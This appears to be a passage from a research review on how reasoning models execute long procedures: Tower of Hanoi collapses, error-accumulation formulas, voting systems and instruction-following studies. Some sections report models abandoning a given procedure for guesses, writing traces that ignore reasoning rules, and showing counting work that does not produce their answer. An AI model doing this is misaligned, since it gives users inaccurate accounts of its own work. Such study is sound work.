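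How the software handles old reasoning can matter as much as the model. When Pai and Xian removed the reasoning from earlier turns, success collapsed, even though the model, the prompt and the input stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that deleting old reasoning generally helps, which the second explanation for the Qwen3 results might suggest. The effect may depend on how the developer trained each model to use its earlier reasoning.

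Thresholds and token limits also differ. Sinha and colleagues used a threshold of 80% for long lists and 50% for the one-word turns. If the formula held, the 50% horizons for the long lists would be about three times the figures in the table. They also limited thinking models to 32,000 output tokens, or about 15 tokens per word on a list of 2,176 words. A model that wrote 100 tokens per word would reach the limit after 320 words, however accurately it added.

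Nobody appears to have published comparable step counts for the strongest closed models of 2026. Panda and colleagues tested recent open-weight models, such as Kimi-K2.5, but no closed ones. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but on a very different task, writing code for 3D worlds. A step in this benchmark is a stage in a chain of physical events that the code has to make work, which is far harder than looking up a number and adding it. On one part of the benchmark, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code were about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

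## Why do reasoning models fail at puzzles when the algorithm is in the prompt?

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed at a well-known puzzle at about the same point whether or not the prompt contained an algorithm for solving it. Critics soon offered other explanations, including accumulated errors, limits on output length, a choice to stop early and the lack of tools.

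### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, all stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This is the shortest solution for three disks, with 1 the smallest and each peg listed from bottom to top:

| Move | Disk | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
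| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | | | 3 2 1 |

The usual solution is recursive. To move n disks from A to C, move the top n − 1 disks to B, move the largest disk to C, then move the n − 1 disks from B onto it. The same method moves the smaller stacks, down to a single disk. The number of moves, M(n), is 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

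Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the procedure without changing the rule, so the puzzle is a convenient test of execution.

### The collapse at about eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and to compare DeepSeek's R1 with V3. It also tested o3-mini and a distilled version of R1. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without running any code. A simulator checked each move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

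On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored about zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

The amount of thinking increased with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse, then unexpectedly decreased, even though the models were mostly far below their output limits. The decrease was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

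The researchers then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at roughly the same point. They had expected an improvement, because finding a method should take much more work than carrying one out. They concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

### Did the algorithm tell the models anything new?

The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example of recursion, so the models may have already known the algorithm. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give firm figures. If the models knew the algorithm and struggled only to carry it out, including it in the prompt would make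 little difference. In that case, Apple's result is still evidence of a limit on execution, but comparing prompts with and without the algorithm adds little to that evidence.

Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. It has n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap, and the two colours must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over a checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Including the algorithm in the prompt again made no meaningful difference.

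However, the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that loops over the board, tries the possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it might have to do far more work than writing down the 24 moves that solve the puzzle for four checkers of each colour. Both prompts also presented the algorithm as something the model could use as a scratchpad, which left it free to use another method. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of following a procedure than it first appears.

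### Output limits and stopping early

Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves takes about 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 10,230 for 10 and 81,910 for 13. Claude and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is too few for 13 disks but far more than 8 disks need. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen put the limit at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step. In the revised version, Lawsen accepts that they don't, and that the collapse comes well before the token limit.

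Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also calculate a limit of about 13 disks and claim that it matches the point where Apple's models failed. But those models were already failing at 8 disks, and the tokens they spent on thinking don't explain the difference.

Lawsen now argues that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model broke off its list with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. Choosing to stop may explain some short answers and part of the decrease in thinking, but it can't explain wrong moves, because a model that merely stopped would leave an incomplete list of legal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10.

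The two kinds of failure may still be connected. According to Lawsen, models skip the intermediate states on large puzzles and go straight to the final list of moves. The list doesn't record where the disks are, so the model has to work out their positions from everything it has written so far. Skipping the intermediate states to save thinking tokens could therefore lead to illegal moves later.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the resulting position. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request on puzzles it couldn't solve. Output length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse.

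The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The pair began to struggle at only 4 disks. In most runs, they made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Unsolvable river crossings

In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, the model must get n actors and their n agents across a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution when n is six or more and k is three. Apple had included such cases and scored every answer to them as a failure.

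In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion stands because most models failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings, and made their first mistake at about the fourth crossing.

That defence holds for the models they tested but not for reasoning models in general. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with two-person boats, the size Apple used for three pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across.

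The puzzle with 100 pairs takes almost 200 crossings, but the solution is simple. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Gemini could evidently carry out a long procedure when each round was almost the same as the last. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next move depends on the positions of all the disks or on an exact count of the moves so far, so it is much easier to lose track.

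### Letting the model write a program

Khan and colleagues object that Apple made the models write out the moves themselves, when a capable problem solver would write a program. Without tools, o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning GPT-4o solved the smaller puzzles, usually with a program that searched all the possibilities.

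GPT-4o and o4-mini both judged a full search impractical for a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o adopted a faulty rule, used Python to generate the moves and presented an invalid solution. O4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it found the error by running a simulation and switched to moving people in pairs, which worked. This case study covers only two models and one kind of puzzle, not the Tower of Hanoi. It suggests that a reasoning model may be better at checking a program's results, which matters when the method is uncertain.

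Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of their test, just as software would in an exam on integration by hand. Both sides have a point. Letting the model write code makes sense for someone who needs the solution, but the interpreter then executes the procedure, so a correct answer doesn't show how many steps the model could have carried out itself.

### Small errors that add up

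A model can know the algorithm and still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake on a step. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete all 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in only about 36% of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36).

But Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, the assumption behind the simple horizon formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on 5 disks, which take 31 moves. If "almost perfect" means 95%, its step accuracy was about 99.8%. At that rate it should have solved about two thirds of the 8-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none.

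In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a formula that allows for a steeper fall in accuracy. They assume that the model's attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors build up as the task gets longer. The model picks a wrong token only once the total error passes a threshold.

In their model, the error can point in q directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. The error in each direction is a normally distributed random number, and its standard deviation grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The accuracy, a, is the probability that the largest error during the task stays below the threshold:

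a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. Equivalently, a is the probability that the squares of q standard normal numbers add up to less than q/(rc²). For short tasks that bound is very large, so accuracy stays near 100%. Accuracy falls quickly as c approaches and passes 1/√r.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, all with thinking on, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. The prompt gave a non-recursive rule in which the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number's binary form identifies the disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so the second-smallest disk moves, as in the table for three disks. Each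 disk travels round the pegs in the same direction every time, so the only other thing the model needs is that disk's current position.

Accuracy still collapsed on long tasks. The table compares the values Raju and Netrapalli fitted for Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0) with a constant step accuracy chosen to match at 115 moves.

| Moves | Accuracy from the fitted formula | Accuracy at a constant 99.57% per move |
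| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 60 | 99% | 77% |
| 115 | 61% | 61% |
| 200 | 20% | 43% |

The formula produces a long plateau followed by a rapid fall, the shape Apple described as a collapse. Accuracy can therefore fall suddenly without a sudden change in how the model works.

Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the errors. R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness. It did slightly worse, failing at 8 disks, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with random sampling. But this result rules out only errors from sampling, and Raju and Netrapalli argue that the error arises earlier, when the model computes which token is most likely.

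The formula fits most of the data well, but it overestimates how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash reverses short lists, and it fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when they made Pro follow a prescribed addition algorithm, which supports their suspicion.

A good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many gradual declines, and a version in which errors add up independently fits about as well. The researchers didn't examine the models' attention directly, but they found that Flash multiplied more accurately when the prompt had it label each digit with its place, as expected if the model had been attending to the wrong digits. However, the new prompt also broke the calculation into more written steps,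 so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

R1's results also suggest that familiarity matters. On the relabelled puzzle, its fitted accuracy falls to about 60% after 34 moves, and the formula gives well under 1% for 255 moves. Yet R1 solved 18% of Apple's 8-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 moves. It may have relied partly on sequences it had seen in training, although differences in the prompts or in how the researchers ran it could also have contributed.

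### A million moves without a mistake

If occasional slips are the problem, a system can correct them at each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and they report that fairly small non-reasoning models were enough.

In MAKER, each model call produces one move and the resulting position. The next call receives that position but none of the earlier history. For every move, the system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards replies with warning signs such as a broken format, because a badly formatted reply is more likely to contain a wrong move.

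If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that picks the right move 99% of the time would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million moves. If the winning move has to lead by four votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 1 in 96 million, and the system has a 99% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

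This also helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro could fail at around 8 disks even when each request started from the current position. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues accepted the first answer every time, without voting. At 99% accuracy per move, only about 8% of runs would complete the 255 moves needed for 8 disks.

Each model call in MAKER carries out only one step, so its success doesn't show that a language model can follow a million-step procedure by itself. A program stores the position, passes it on, counts the votes and determines when to stop, much as a program fed Gemini two symbols at a time in the Turing machine experiment by Schuurmans and colleagues. The model only has to choose the correct next move more often than any particular wrong one. Because it has so little to keep track of, a non-reasoning model can do the job, and a long reasoning trace is much less useful.

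### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this condition on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They put an optimal strategy in the prompt, with a rule for choosing each move, and had the models write the position after every move. The models either wrote the whole solution in one response, did as many steps as they could before restarting from the latest position, or made a separate call for each step.

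Separate calls generally worked best, even compared with restarts, which also keep the context short. This fits with self-conditioning, since a separate call contains no earlier mistakes for the model to imitate. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, so voting could correct its mistakes. Checker Jumping had a few steps that models got wrong more than half the time. The models usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, for example by dropping one checker from a long row of the same colour. More votes on such a step make the wrong answer more likely to win.

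Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. For each step, the system first samples several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all match. If they differ, the model writes eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the current step by a vote among these sequences. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved Checker Jumping.

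| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Separate calls | Separate calls with voting | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers of each colour but 96% of those with 16. Success therefore depended less on the number of moves than on whether the puzzle contained a step the model kept getting wrong. Apple had found a similar pattern in the Tower of Hanoi, where Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

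The extra context made a large difference on these steps. On the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Isolating every step protects the model from its earlier mistakes but can also remove useful information. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

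GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these puzzle experiments, and it is well behind GPT-6 Astra and the other leading systems of autumn 2026. LEAD also uses many tokens. For the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, the researchers had to increase the number of initial answers per step to 70, because with fewer, the model's answers too often agreed but were wrong. Each solution took about 43.5 million tokens, or roughly 135,000 per move.

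## When do reasoning models ignore or abandon the procedure they were given?

In most of the experiments so far, a model tried to carry out a procedure and made a mistake. A model can also fail by doing something other than what the prompt asked. Suppose a user asks a model to reverse each four-letter chunk of a string, reason about one chunk at a time, and reply with only the finished string. The model might reverse the chunks correctly but add an explanation to its reply. It might reverse the whole string at once in its reasoning trace. If the string is very long, it might stop working through the chunks and guess.

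### Losing a constraint on the answer

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, some of which depend on others. For most models, the researchers compared ordinary answers with answers given when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The table shows the percentage of constraints satisfied, without and with reasoning, for some of these comparisons.

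| Model | Source of the reasoning | IFEval, without | IFEval, with | ComplexBench, without | ComplexBench, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Prompt | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking mode | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
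| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Separate model | 85.2 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |

The paper is much stronger evidence about step-by-step prompts than about reasoning models. Prompting for reasoning lowered almost every score, and all the large drops came from this prompting. In the two comparisons with a true reasoning model, scores fell by between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and reasoning may not be the cause, because V3 and R1 also differ in other parts of their training.

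The researchers also read the answers and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON (a strict data format) or use a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple constraint such as a word limit, or when it added unrequested text, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. When models reasoned first, a smaller share of their attention went to the words stating the constraints as they wrote the answer. This may partly explain the failures, but a long trace also adds many tokens that compete for attention, so a smaller share doesn't prove that the model lost the information.

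Li and colleagues tried four remedies. Adding worked examples of typical failures to the prompt badly hurt several models. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fell from 77% to 45% on IFEval. Having the model review its own answer helped most models on IFEval but lowered most scores on ComplexBench. In the other two, either the model itself or a trained classifier chose which prompts to use reasoning on. The classifier recovered much of the loss on IFEval, but 10 of the 13 models in the results table still did worse than when they never reasoned.

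Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same models. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model satisfied every constraint fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models. It rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three Tencent Hunyuan models and did not change in a fourth. Between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass, but changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the averages.

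Thinking tended to help with constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and to hurt with constraints on exact form, where one stray comma is enough to fail. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in Qwen3 is partly a product of the sorting. Hunyuan is a better test, and there thinking raised scores by 11 to 20 points in the first group and lowered them by 5 to 10 points in the second. Answer length explains much of the loss on exact form, which across the Qwen3 models was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 points when the answers with and without thinking were of similar length.

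A model can show these losses and still execute procedures better. Written steps help by storing intermediate results, which a model doesn't need in order to obey a ban on commas. The ban applies to every token of the final answer, so a longer answer offers more chances to break it. A model could reverse every chunk correctly in its trace, then break the ban by introducing the result with "Sure, here it is". Thinking may also have little left to improve on short tasks that a model can already do. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, found almost no difference between thinking and non-thinking modes of Gemma4-31B on four tasks where scores were near the maximum. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off.

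### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Researchers need the raw trace to check whether a model obeyed an instruction about how to reason. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six rules for the reasoning: use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas. In a second condition, the researchers asked the models to write their reasoning in the visible answer, between special tags, and applied the same rule there.

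On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of traces. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed it in 78.7% of answers and 25.0% of traces. No trace from any model followed the rule on JSON or on capital letters.

Even the successes may overstate how well the models complied. On the language rule, 14 of the 52 prompts asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. Every model scored at least that, and R1 scored 100%. Similarly, the researchers set the word limit so that gpt-oss-120b would meet it about 20% of the time without being told to.

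However, the prompt's wording may have made the gap look larger. The instruction to "format your reasoning" according to the rule did not specify the hidden trace, so a model could reasonably have applied it to the explanation in its answer.

*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports behaviour that fits this interpretation, even though its instruction was about the thinking. Several open-weight reasoning models were asked to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." On 198 science questions, only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and only slightly more. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B instead put the sentence at the start of the visible answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus included it in about 90% of cases, but usually at the end of its thinking, and Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere. The models failed in the same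 ways when given a sentence more relevant to the task, about checking the question before solving it.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and gives little weight to the trace. Models also complied less often on harder sets of questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance across the five sets averaged 0.78. It was positive for all six models, though each correlation is based on only five data points.

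Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by about 17 points, but compliance stayed below 45% for every model. Part of that gain came from shorter second traces, which met the word limit more easily. The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 corrected examples, which raised compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered accuracy on the questions from 77% to 73%. Training on more examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

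Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got much better results with Qwen3-32B in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. In their method, an editor (a program, GPT-5 or both) finds the first place where a trace breaks the rule and replaces, on average, fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there until it breaks the rule again or finishes. They then train the model to produce only the replacement tokens at those points. One version uses a fixed set of edits, and the other makes new ones as the model improves. The table gives results, in percent, for both versions and two more common forms of training.

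| Training | Compliance with the six rules | Compliance with new instructions | Accuracy on olympiad mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Imitating GPT-5's complete responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Fixed edits | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The same model can therefore follow the six rules almost every time, with little loss of mathematical skill, after training that changes only a few tokens in each trace. This suggests that the original failures came mostly from habit. The new habit was fairly narrow, though, because the version that did best on the six rules followed new instructions only a third of the time. These instructions, which are closer to real procedures than a ban on commas, asked the model to include a draft answer, divide its reasoning into a fixed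 series of labelled parts, or compare two approaches before choosing one.

Yakovleva and colleagues also tested a multi-step procedure in which the model had to draft a response, review the draft against a constraint, and revise it if the review found a violation. Without training, Qwen3-32B never completed this procedure when asked to, but after training with edits it did so in 92% of responses.

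The trained model went through the steps but often did them poorly. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, it noticed the problem and revised the draft in only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so the procedure repaired about one faulty draft in nine. When a prompt contained a single constraint of a type used in training, the trained model satisfied it 96% of the time with the procedure, compared with 85% for the original model without it. On other types of constraint, the trained model scored 91% and the original model 93%.

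### Asking a model to work chunk by chunk

These experiments give users good reason to doubt that a trace followed an instruction to process a text in chunks, although none of them asked models to do this. The answer may look as if the model worked chunk by chunk even if it didn't. For example, a model told to reverse "abcdefghijkl" four letters at a time could reverse the whole string in its trace, rearrange the result into "dcbahgfelkji", and then write an answer with a heading for each chunk and the right four letters under each.

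This is harmless if the user only wants the string. It matters more when the user chose the procedure to make the model read everything. A model asked to assess a long report section by section might form an opinion from the introduction and a few striking passages, then write a paragraph for every section. The headings would match the instruction, and the reader couldn't easily tell which sections the model had considered closely.

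Asking the model for its intermediate results helps, because models follow rules far more often in the answer and the user can check the results there. This helps most when each result depends on details of its chunk, such as a count or an exact quotation. Only a program that sends the chunks separately guarantees that the model receives them one at a time.

### Replacing the rules with a guess

A model may also begin with a sound method and drop it when the task gets large. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, studied this with formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. The prompt contains a grammar and a string, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. This is one of their small examples:

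| Rule | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| S → A B | A complete string is an A followed by a B |
| A → C D | An A is a C followed by a D |
| B → E F | A B is an E followed by an F |
| C → t43, D → t51, E → t66, F → t72 | Each of these letters stands for one symbol |

The string "t43 t51 t66 t72" is valid because its first half is an A and its second half is a B. Swapping the first two symbols makes it invalid, because no rule puts a D before a C. In larger grammars, many rules can apply to the same part of a string, so the model has to try different ways of dividing it.

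The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules that combine two parts, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with 70%, while o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 59%. Two non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 mini and the larger GPT-4.1, scored 63% and 54%, so the reasoning models had no consistent lead.

Some models were very accurate on the smallest grammars. Accuracy then fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of combining rules doubled, and near 500 rules every model scored at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped quickly once strings reached somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

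Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 read the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models and classify each attempt as rule-based or as a guess from surface features, such as the length of the string. The share of rule-based attempts peaked on very short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer. Some guesses reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, one model correctly rejected a string but explained that it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

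The models' output also peaked on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank as the strings got longer. It should have grown, because the work in the standard algorithm increases with the cube of the string's length. A string of 50 symbols takes 125 times as much work as one of 10. The models were well below the limit, so a simple lack of tokens, which is the problem on some long inputs, can't explain the decline. It resembles the reduced effort on hard puzzles in Apple's experiments.

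Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting", but their evidence about reasoning models is indirect. The three models whose text they classified are non-reasoning models. The researchers had no access to the traces of o3 and o4-mini, so they inferred from the falling token counts that these models had also started to guess. A short trace could in principle come from a quick, valid rejection, since a single impossible symbol can be enough to rule out a string. But accuracy also fell, which makes guessing more likely.

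The experiment is also weaker evidence of disobedience than it might seem, because the prompt supplied rules but no list of steps and allowed any reasoning strategy. A model that guessed was abandoning its own method rather than one the user had specified.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that accept images on following a path of connected dots, and some prompts included instructions for tracing the path. When the dots were sparse, the models' reasoning usually moved from one dot to the next. When the dots were dense, the models tried to reconstruct the whole picture from rings, angles and distances, even when they had written the tracing instructions themselves. Their reasoning got longer as the images got denser, so a model can abandon a procedure without reasoning for less time.

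When a model is asked to count, its trace may contain little of the counting procedure. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count and found that in 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces had broken off, as in the arithmetic procedures that ended without a readable answer. In others, the model described counting without doing it or approved a number that had appeared before the counting began. Models also gave the right count in 80 cases where the list was longer than they could reliably handle, and in 30 of these the trace contained no actual count.

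## How does a model keep its place and its intermediate results?

A program that reverses each chunk of "abcdefghijkl" could be as short as this:

```
results = []
i = 0
while i < 3:
    results.append(reverse(chunks[i]))
    i = i + 1
```

The variable `results` stores the reversed chunks, and `i` records which chunk is next. The loop applies the same operation each time, and the condition `i < 3` stops it. A language model working through the procedure needs a way to do each of these jobs. It can keep information in the text it has written or in its activations, the numbers its layers compute for every token. Most of the evidence on activations comes from fairly small open-weight models.

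### Probes and causal interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. To look for a running count, researchers record the activations at many points during a count, label each recording with the correct number, train the probe on some recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations contain the count or something that varies with it, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

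*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* reports that Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 when the prompt contained "apple" ten times, separated only by spaces, even though a probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from every layer. In layer 14 of 16, the part of the layer that processes each token separately changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8. Switching that part off changed the answer, so it helps cause the error. The probe result is less conclusive because prompts with more apples are also longer, and the probe may have picked up the length.

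In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the model or in its text and check whether the output changes. They can set an activation to zero, replace it with one from another run, or edit a written token. In the program above, changing `i` from 1 to 2 would make the loop skip the second chunk. If a model has an internal record of its place, changing that record should have a similar effect.

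### Finding the next record in a long passage

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 records in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. A typical record gives Seoul's score in the 2024 city score audit as 86. They compared thinking on and off in ten models that have both modes, and compared thinking and non-thinking models in two further pairs. With thinking off, the model had to reply with only the total.

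In the 1,000-token passages, median accuracy without thinking was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Averaged over all passage lengths and record counts, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. The table shows these averages for five of the groups.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55% | 99% |
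| Gemma-4-E4B | 29% | 79% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 3 8B (separate models) | 50% | 78% |

This comparison is with direct answers, so the gain may come from writing a list rather than from anything specific to the thinking mode. Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers turned thinking off in two models and told them to list every record as a bullet point and then give the total. On passages of about 10,000 tokens with up to 10 records, Qwen3-8B got the whole list and the total right in 297 of 300 cases (99%), and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 229 (76%). With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave the right total for 97% of similar passages and Gemma-4-E4B for 70%, so the thinking mode had no clear advantage over telling the model to make a list.

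Accuracy with thinking fell when a long passage contained many records. Shan and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for horizon length. If the model has a chance γ of missing any one record, it finds all N with probability (1 − γ)ᴺ. With a separate γ for each passage length and a small constant rate of other failures, the formula predicted median accuracy for record counts left out of the fit, with a typical error of 3.6 points. The fit uses only final answers, so γ doesn't directly measure how often the model misses a record.

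Some failures had causes other than missing a record. In 100,000-token passages with a single record, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 runs without thinking and only 14 of 30 with thinking. In 12 of the thinking runs, the model used up its 4,096 output tokens, usually by repeating the same phrases. It evidently lacked a reliable rule for when to stop, even with only one record to count.

When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answer without thinking, the attention heads that attend to the records spread their attention over most of them at once, just before the model gives its answer. When the models think, certain heads attend to one record at a time. In one example, just before Qwen wrote the next item in its list, about 90% of the attention that one head gave to the records went to that item's record.

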